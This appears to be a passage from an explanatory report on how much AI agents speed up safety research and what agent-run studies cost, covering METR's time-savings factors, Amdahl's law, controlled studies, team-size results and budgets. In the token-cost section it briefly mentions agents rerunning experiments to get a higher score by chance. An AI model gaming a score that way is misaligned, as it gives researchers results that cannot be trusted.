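| C | 1.40 | 1.48 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| D | 1.17 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| E | 1.19 | 1.29 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| F | 1.26 | 1.38 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

People who ran more agents at once tended to have higher factors. But concurrency doesn't explain all of the differences. If it did, the last column would be about the same for everyone, but it ranges from 2 to 5. If Staff A had saved only as much per agent as Staff G, Staff A's factor would have been about 4.7 instead of 11.6.

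Long unattended runs may explain part of the remaining difference. An agent that works alone for three hours after a single message keeps concurrency at one but uses ten minutes of the person's counted time. Staff A's detailed plans make such runs possible. In his session with the largest saving, the judge estimated that the work would have taken 785 minutes without AI, and METR attributed about four minutes of his time to it, a factor of 196. A few sessions like this probably don't account for his overall result, because his mean and median savings per session were fairly close.

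The kind of work may also matter. A day with many tasks that are easy to delegate would raise both the number of agents and the time saved, even if running agents side by side had no effect of its own. METR thinks workflows designed for concurrency may substantially increase the factor, but it can't confirm this from its data.

### Why the factors are probably too high

METR considers the factor a soft upper bound on how much more productive a person becomes, partly because people take on different work when agents make it quick. In the comparison with human estimates, a staff member judged that they wouldn't have done 3.5 of eight pull requests without AI. Those made up about 47% of the estimated hours. METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks", which are nice to have but worth doing only because AI has made them quick.

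If 47% of the 40 hours in the sycophancy example were work of this kind, only about 21 hours would remain, and the factor would fall from 4 to 2.1. That figure would be too low if the extra work had some value. For example, an interactive chart of all six remedies might help the researcher notice a pattern, even if it wouldn't have been worth two days of programming.

The judge's estimates also tend to be too high. It often counts a task as successful if the user leaves without complaining. It reads each session separately, so if a second session redoes work that failed in the first, it may count the same work twice. It also estimates how long the work would take an experienced engineer in general, while METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in and would finish sooner. When METR asked several staff members how much faster Claude Code had made them on particular days, they all gave lower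 figures than the judge had.

Finally, the transcripts cover only the tasks people chose to do with Claude Code. They leave out meetings, reading and work that agents do badly, which also take up part of the working day.

### Half of which day?

In an example from METR, a researcher spends four hours coding with Claude Code, with a time savings factor of 4, and four hours in meetings, which AI doesn't speed up. Without AI, the same work would take 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 hours. The researcher does it in eight, so the overall factor is 20 / 8 = 2.5.

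Amdahl's law gives a lower answer to what sounds like the same question. The law comes from a 1967 paper about parallel processors, according to *AI's most important number has never been measured*. If a share p of the original work becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose coding takes up half of an eight-hour day, meetings take up the other half, and coding becomes four times faster. The four hours of coding shrink to one, the meetings still take four, and the day's work takes five hours instead of eight. The speed-up is 8 / 5 = 1.6.

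Both calculations are correct, but they measure the "half" at different times. In METR's example, coding takes half the day after the speed-up. Without AI, coding would have taken 16 of the 20 hours, or 80%. Putting p = 0.8 into Amdahl's law also gives 2.5.

The difference grows as agents get faster. If coding was half of the original work, the overall speed-up can never exceed 2, because the meetings still take four hours. If coding is half of the day with AI, there is no such limit. A factor of 100 on coding would then give an overall factor of 50.5, but only if the researcher would otherwise have spent 400 hours on the code, which hardly anyone would have done.

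In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) distinguishes the speed-up on old tasks, which people would do without AI, from the speed-up on new tasks, which they choose once they have AI.

| Work being compared | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks: the original four hours of coding, plus meetings | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| New tasks: four times as much coding, plus the same meetings | 20 | 8 | 2.5 |

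The increase in value should lie between the figure for the old tasks and the figure for the new ones. The first leaves out the benefit of doing more of the work that AI has made faster, and the second includes work that wasn't worth the time it used to take. METR's mathematical appendix shows that this holds for someone who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value. They must also know how much AI helps with each task, and researchers often don't.

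METR's note illustrates the point with a formula in which value is the square root of the product of two kinds of output. For the researcher's day, the formula gives an increase from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 16) = 8, so value doubles. A different formula could give a multiple closer to 1.6 or 2.5, depending on how well extra code can make up for a lack of discussion.

### From more code to more research

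Thomas Kwa uses a similar formula to estimate how much more Anthropic's researchers achieve. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI doesn't help with anything else, Kwa (2026) calculates that output rises by

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, after he allows for AI speeding up routine code more than important code. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

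The main doubt is whether eight times as many lines means eight times as much useful code. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for comparable tasks when they could use AI, though that estimate is very uncertain. If the same were true at Anthropic, its output of useful code would have risen about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate would fall to around 2. Researchers may also write code that barely helps their research, such as a viewer for a project's task list, or spend more time coding because they enjoy it more than they used to.

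More output per researcher also doesn't speed up a whole field by the same amount, because experiments need computing power. Kwa cites a rough model in which the speed of AI research is proportional to researchers' output raised to the power 0.55. In that model, if researchers produced 2.8 times as much and computing power stayed the same, research would go about 1.8 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's effect on the company's overall progress was well short of a doubling.

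Checking can limit output even more strictly. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-generated code and human review. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. At 0, output rises only if both increase together. If code and review count equally and the amount of review stays the same, quadrupling the code raises output by only 25%, and no amount of code can raise it by more than 26%.

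Kwa thinks the limit is looser for research as a whole. If the elasticity between coding and a researcher's other work were as low as 0.3, Anthropic's staff would have had to code 114 times faster, and spend only 3.5% of their time on it, to produce eight times as much code. Kwa finds this implausible. The two results can both be true, because coding depends more closely on code review than on the rest of a researcher's work.

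Agents can also finish all the programming without advancing the research. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes the experiment behind the two rejected agent-written papers. The agents had six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing power and the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions. They completed the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original researchers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6. A time savings factor for this work could still include weeks of saved engineering time.

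### How concurrency upset a controlled study

With a controlled experiment, researchers don't have to guess how long work would have taken without AI. In METR's first such experiment, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task before starting it, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for it.

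METR (2026) now estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers returning from the first experiment and by 4% for new recruits. The interval for the first estimate runs from 38% less time to 9% more, and for the second from 15% less to 9% more. An 18% reduction corresponds to a time savings factor of only about 1.2.

METR considers these results unreliable, partly because of concurrency. Developers had to record how long they spent on each task, but some worked on an unrelated task while they waited for an agent. Suppose a developer works on two tasks at once for an hour and divides their attention equally. Each task takes half an hour of their time, but if they record an hour for each, the total is two hours and the benefit of doing both at once is missing from the data. The experiment also wasn't designed to measure this benefit, because it randomised tasks one by one.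 METR wants future studies to let people work on several tasks together, or to give them larger tasks they can divide among agents.

A more serious problem, according to METR, is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. One developer completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective.

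So the experiment probably understates the benefit, because it misses the tasks where people expect AI to help most. The transcript analysis probably overstates it, because it includes only tasks for which people chose to use AI. But the true benefit for safety researchers needn't lie between the two results, because the studies covered different people and the experiment's open-source tasks may have little in common with safety research.

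### What people think they gain

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The survey covered value as well as speed. For example, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

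The median answer to the speed question was 3, while the medians for the three value questions were between 1.4 and 2. So respondents seem to recognise that some of the work they do faster isn't worth much more to them. METR had expected an even larger gap. Its example is someone who spends a tenth of the week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI speeds up nothing else, the speed measure for that week is 3.9 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), although the website may add little value.

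On one of the value questions, the median respondent put their gain at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group it examined. METR suspects this is because its staff know how wrong such estimates can be. Developers in its first experiment believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about as much. But the staff's work may differ from other people's, or they may have become too cautious.

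METR also looked closely at seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see the resulting work in public for two of them, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain. The sample wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI.

### Do more agents solve harder problems?

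All these studies concern people working with agents they already have. Naam argues that adding more agents mostly adds speed and does much less for the ability to solve hard problems. He thinks the results of larger teams grow logarithmically at best, whereas some forecasts of runaway AI progress assume that doubling the number of AI researchers at least doubles the results. On a logarithmic curve, if going from one agent to ten raises a score by five points, going from ten to 100 adds another five, and so does going from 100 to 1,000. In the worst cases, the score stops rising altogether.

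Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 support this view. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. Noam Brown, who works on teams of agents at OpenAI, also doubts that the number of agents was decisive when 10,000 of them solved a famous mathematical problem. In comments reported by Understanding AI, Brown said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, and attributed most of the success to the underlying model.

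In a post on research spending, METR (2026) observes that agents do better than people when the budget for a task is small and worse when it is large, because additional spending on agents brings less and less improvement. Its examples are benchmarks from 2024 and 2025, so the point at which people overtake agents may have moved since.

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) also found no benefit from a team. On 134 simulated household tasks, a single agent and a team of agents with different roles both succeeded 73.9% of the time, even though the team used two to three times the computing power. But these tasks consist mostly of steps that must be done in order, so a team has little work to divide.

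Other experiments suggest that teams can improve results as well as save time. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley compared teams with single agents that had plenty of time. The teams scored higher on some benchmarks, and on one task only the team finished. Understanding AI notes that teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress as they went, as they can in much empirical AI research.

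*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against a simple limit. It compared the best result from 100 agents working alone with the best from ten separate teams of ten. The teams won on 10 of 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. The gains were largest on tasks where a single agent rarely succeeded. On a mathematical formalisation task, the best lone agent scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 55. Faster work can't explain this difference, because both groups had the same number of agents. The advantage was smaller at the scale one person usually manages. With ten agents in total, a team scored 10% higher on average than the best of ten working alone.

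However, putting all 100 agents in one team worked badly. On the four tasks where the study tried it, scores fell as the team grew from 64 agents to 100, and ten teams of ten did 8% to 30% better. On two of the tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone. Naam is right that adding agents to one team can stop helping, but the limit depends on how the agents are organised. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly argues that research progress in general depends on how much effort people have and how much of it they can use at once, and that technology may improve both.

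Extra agents could be valuable even if they only made work faster. A safety researcher who learns in one day that a fix makes the model contradict everyone can try another the next morning.

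## What the agents cost

A study run by agents has three costs: tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), time on graphics processors (GPUs) for experiments, and the researcher's unbilled hours instructing the agents and checking their work. Published figures usually cover only one or two of these.

### What the published figures include

| Figure | Model calls | GPU time for experiments | People's time |
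|---|---|---|---|
| About $22 per agent-hour, Wen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| About $4 per agent-hour, Chen and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Over $600 a day for the median researcher, OpenAI | Yes, at API prices | No | No |

Anthropic's April study cost roughly $18,000 for 800 agent-hours. The total leaves out the time people spent building the tests, tuning the earlier methods and checking the results. The August figure of $4 covers only model calls. Each method also needed about half an hour of training on an H200, a powerful GPU, and more time for scoring. So the two figures don't show that agents became five times cheaper between April and August.

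Chen and colleagues compare the $4 with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. A team of five agents working for 48 hours would use about $960 of model calls, while a researcher who took the full eight hours to develop one idea would cost $1,200. For sycophancy, the agents tried 221 methods, and training took about 110 GPU-hours, which would add $330 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. The agents still look cheap, but only for a problem for which people had already defined a score. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, similarly warns that in its own cost comparisons, AI may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make it look cheaper than it is on typical work.

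By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of model calls a day, and the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These figures use the prices outside customers pay, so OpenAI's own costs may be lower. An eight-hour day of human work at $150 an hour costs $1,200, so the median researcher's agents cost about half as much as a person, and the 90th-percentile researcher's cost nearly six times as much. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, suggests that a few people are comfortable running many agents while most use them sparingly.

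The growth was very fast. The investor Tunguz reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the median was only $14 a day in late March.

### Why tokens can grow faster than the number of agents

Most of the tokens in an agent's bill are ones it reads. At every step, the harness sends the model the conversation so far, including files the agent opened an hour ago. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. Over 100 steps, the model reads

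2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) ≈ 10 million tokens

Over 200 steps, the agent reads about 40 million tokens. Doubling the length of a session quadruples the reading, unless the harness shortens the conversation. The survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests on software tasks in which agents read more than 150 tokens for every one they wrote.

Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. An agent that reads 15 million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $60 for reading and $2 for writing. Providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed and cached. If all the reading were cached at a tenth of the normal price, the session would cost $8 instead of $62.

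More agents multiply this reading. Six agents that each read the same code and papers pay for them six times. If they also read one another's findings, the total grows faster than the team. Let a be the tokens an agent uses on its own work and b the tokens it uses to read one colleague's findings. A team of n agents then uses

total tokens = n × (a + (n − 1) × b)

With a = 10 million and b = 0.5 million, six agents use 75 million tokens and twelve use 186 million, about 2.5 times as many.

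Because the August agents started a new session for each method, they had to reread the literature survey and the leaderboard each time. If the survey were 50,000 tokens long, reading it 221 times would take about 11 million tokens. Failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, and so do runs that agents repeat to get a higher score by chance. The Claude models that checked each method also used tokens.

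*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) measured how much coding agents communicate in 1,902 runs of small programming tasks. On a task where each agent held part of a specification, messages rose from 6.1 per run with two agents to 71.3 with eight. Teams of eight reread about 10.5 million tokens of cached text per run. Requiring them to coordinate through shared files instead of messages cut the tokens they wrote by about 42%, because an agent could write something once for everyone. But on a task where each agent built on the previous agent's output, the teams already used files, and the same rule increased the tokens they wrote by about 10%.

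*Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that in teams of five agents reviewing code, 29% to 38% of the tokens were context that the receiving agents didn't act on. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* reports that Anthropic's research tool uses 3.75 times as many tokens with several agents as with one.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent fell as teams building web applications grew to about eight agents, then rose in larger teams. Total token use increased throughout, but up to about eight agents it grew more slowly than the team. In smaller teams, giving each agent less work can save more tokens than coordination adds.

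### A budget for the six agents

In the example where the six agents run for ten hours each and five finish their contracts, the researcher spends four hours on the question, the scoring script and the final comparison, and one hour on each agent, for a total of ten hours. Suppose the agents make all 72 training runs their contracts allow, and each run then takes half an hour to score. The budget uses Chen and colleagues' prices for agents and people, and the assumed $3 for GPUs.

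| Item | Amount | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 60 agent-hours | $4 | $240 |
| GPU time | 72 hours | $3 | $216 |
| Researcher | 10 hours | $150 | $1,500 |
| Total | | | $1,956 |

One of the five finished results disappears when the researcher repeats it with new seeds. The other four survive, including any reliable finding that a remedy doesn't work. The useful figure is the cost of each:

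cost per accepted result = (tokens + GPU time + human review) / results that survive checking

Here "human review" covers all ten of the researcher's hours, so each accepted result costs $1,956 / 4 = $489, 77% of which is the researcher's time. Halving those hours would save almost $190 per result if the checks remained as good, compared with $30 from halving the token price.

That condition matters because a researcher can also lower the figure by checking less. Accepting the fifth result without repeating it would reduce the cost to $391 or less but leave a false finding in the study. Comparing two ways of working is only fair if both use the same checks.

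Tokens can also be the largest cost. If the agents used $7,000 worth of tokens, as much as OpenAI's heaviest users do in a day, each accepted result would cost $2,179, and the researcher's time would be 17% of the total.

### When another agent raises the cost

A seventh agent on the same terms would add $40 of tokens, $36 of GPU time and $150 of the researcher's time, or $226 in total. It lowers the average cost only if

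added cost / expected added results < current cost per accepted result

At the current cost of $489, the new agent needs at least a 46% chance of producing a result that survives checking (226 / 489 ≈ 0.46).

| Seventh agent | Added cost | Expected added results | New cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests a separate remedy | $226 | 0.67 | $468 |
| Tests a close variant of another remedy | $226 | 0.25 | $513 |
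| Tests a separate remedy that takes three hours to review | $526 | 0.67 | $532 |
| Repeats another agent's experiment by accident | $226 | 0 | $546 |

The first agent in the table lowers the average because the researcher's four hours of shared work are spread over more results. The third is just as likely to succeed but takes too long to review. It could still be worth running, since its answer might matter more than the other four. In the average, all accepted results count equally, and a deliberate replication counts for nothing even if it prevents a serious mistake.

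An agent without useful work also costs money. In one of Destefanis and Aste's tasks, teams of eight shared a specification that had only four parts. The four agents without a part sent 62% of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything. On another task, an eight-step calculation, teams of two and four succeeded in nine of ten runs, but teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten. They couldn't agree whether to round the figures at each step or only at the end, a decision that no single agent was responsible for.

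Longer runs can raise the cost in the same way. In Anthropic's week-long run on a 72-billion-parameter model, twelve agents found no improvements in the last 80 hours. At $4 per agent-hour, those hours would cost $3,840 in model calls, not counting GPU time. The researcher can't know in advance when a search will stop finding improvements, but can limit how much to spend after the last one.

### Falling prices and rising bills

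The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The price falls by about 47% a quarter on average, starting at 66% and slowing to 32% after two years. One possible reason for the slowdown is that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

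A 13-fold fall would make much less difference to the sycophancy project. The tokens would cost $18 instead of $240, but the total would fall only from $1,956 to $1,734, a drop of 11%. One reader of Epoch AI's article similarly argued that the price of open-ended work should fall more slowly than the price of a benchmark score, because finishing that work also requires retries, checks and a person's approval. Another asked how much of the fall comes from AI companies selling at a loss, which they may not do forever.

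Estimates of how fast costs fall also vary with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites cost-of-pass, the expected cost of getting one correct answer from a model. This cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

Total spending can rise while prices fall, because people buy more. If the price falls 13-fold and use grows 50-fold, spending nearly quadruples. Researchers also tend to move to newer models instead of paying less for last year's performance. Extra spending often improves the result. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* points out that reasoning models do better on many tasks the longer they run. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, finds that raising an agent's compute limit changes which tasks it can solve.

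Companies' total bills are rising too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year. Most of that spending is unrelated to safety research, but it shows that falling unit prices do little to limit total spending.

### Researchers outside the large laboratories

The six-agent study's tokens and GPU time cost less than $500, which a researcher without a laboratory's budget could afford. Working like OpenAI's researchers every day would be harder to afford. The Alignment Project, a fund created by the AI Security Institute, typically gives projects between £50,000 and £1 million, and sometimes access to computing, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. A £50,000 grant, about $63,000, would pay for 105 days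 of model calls at $600 a day, or nine days at $7,000, with nothing left for salaries.

Other grants cover particular costs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers safety researchers working on open models up to $50,000 in credits for the company's training service. The credits would cover the sycophancy project's training many times over, but not its agents' calls to another company's model. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers money, office space and computing, and gives priority to projects whose members will work at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin.

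Rate limits cap how much a customer can use a model in a given period, and money doesn't remove them. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that in March 2026 some heavy users of Claude reached their five-hour limits in 20 minutes. Six agents running at once would use up in 50 minutes an allowance that lasts one agent five hours. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside safety testers often share a single access point and reach its limit before they can finish a thorough evaluation, sometimes with only days until the model's release.

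Limited GPU time can also delay a study. The sycophancy project's 72 GPU-hours of training and scoring would take three days on one GPU, however quickly the agents wrote their code. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives a larger example. Testing one new model design on The Well, a scientific benchmark, takes about 960 hours on an H100 GPU. That is 40 days on a single GPU, and repeating the test to see whether a result was luck takes another 40. In a survey published in 2024, most AI researchers in the US were limited more by data or talent than by computing. Agents may have changed this, because one person can now start far more experiments.

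In late June, the strongest models inside AI companies weren't available to the public at any price, according to *Model access for third parties* (2026). Even outsiders who can use a model may be unable to retrain it, or its safeguards may block requests their research depends on. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship gives outside researchers a stipend, API credits and computing support, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) reports that fellows get no access to the company's internal systems.
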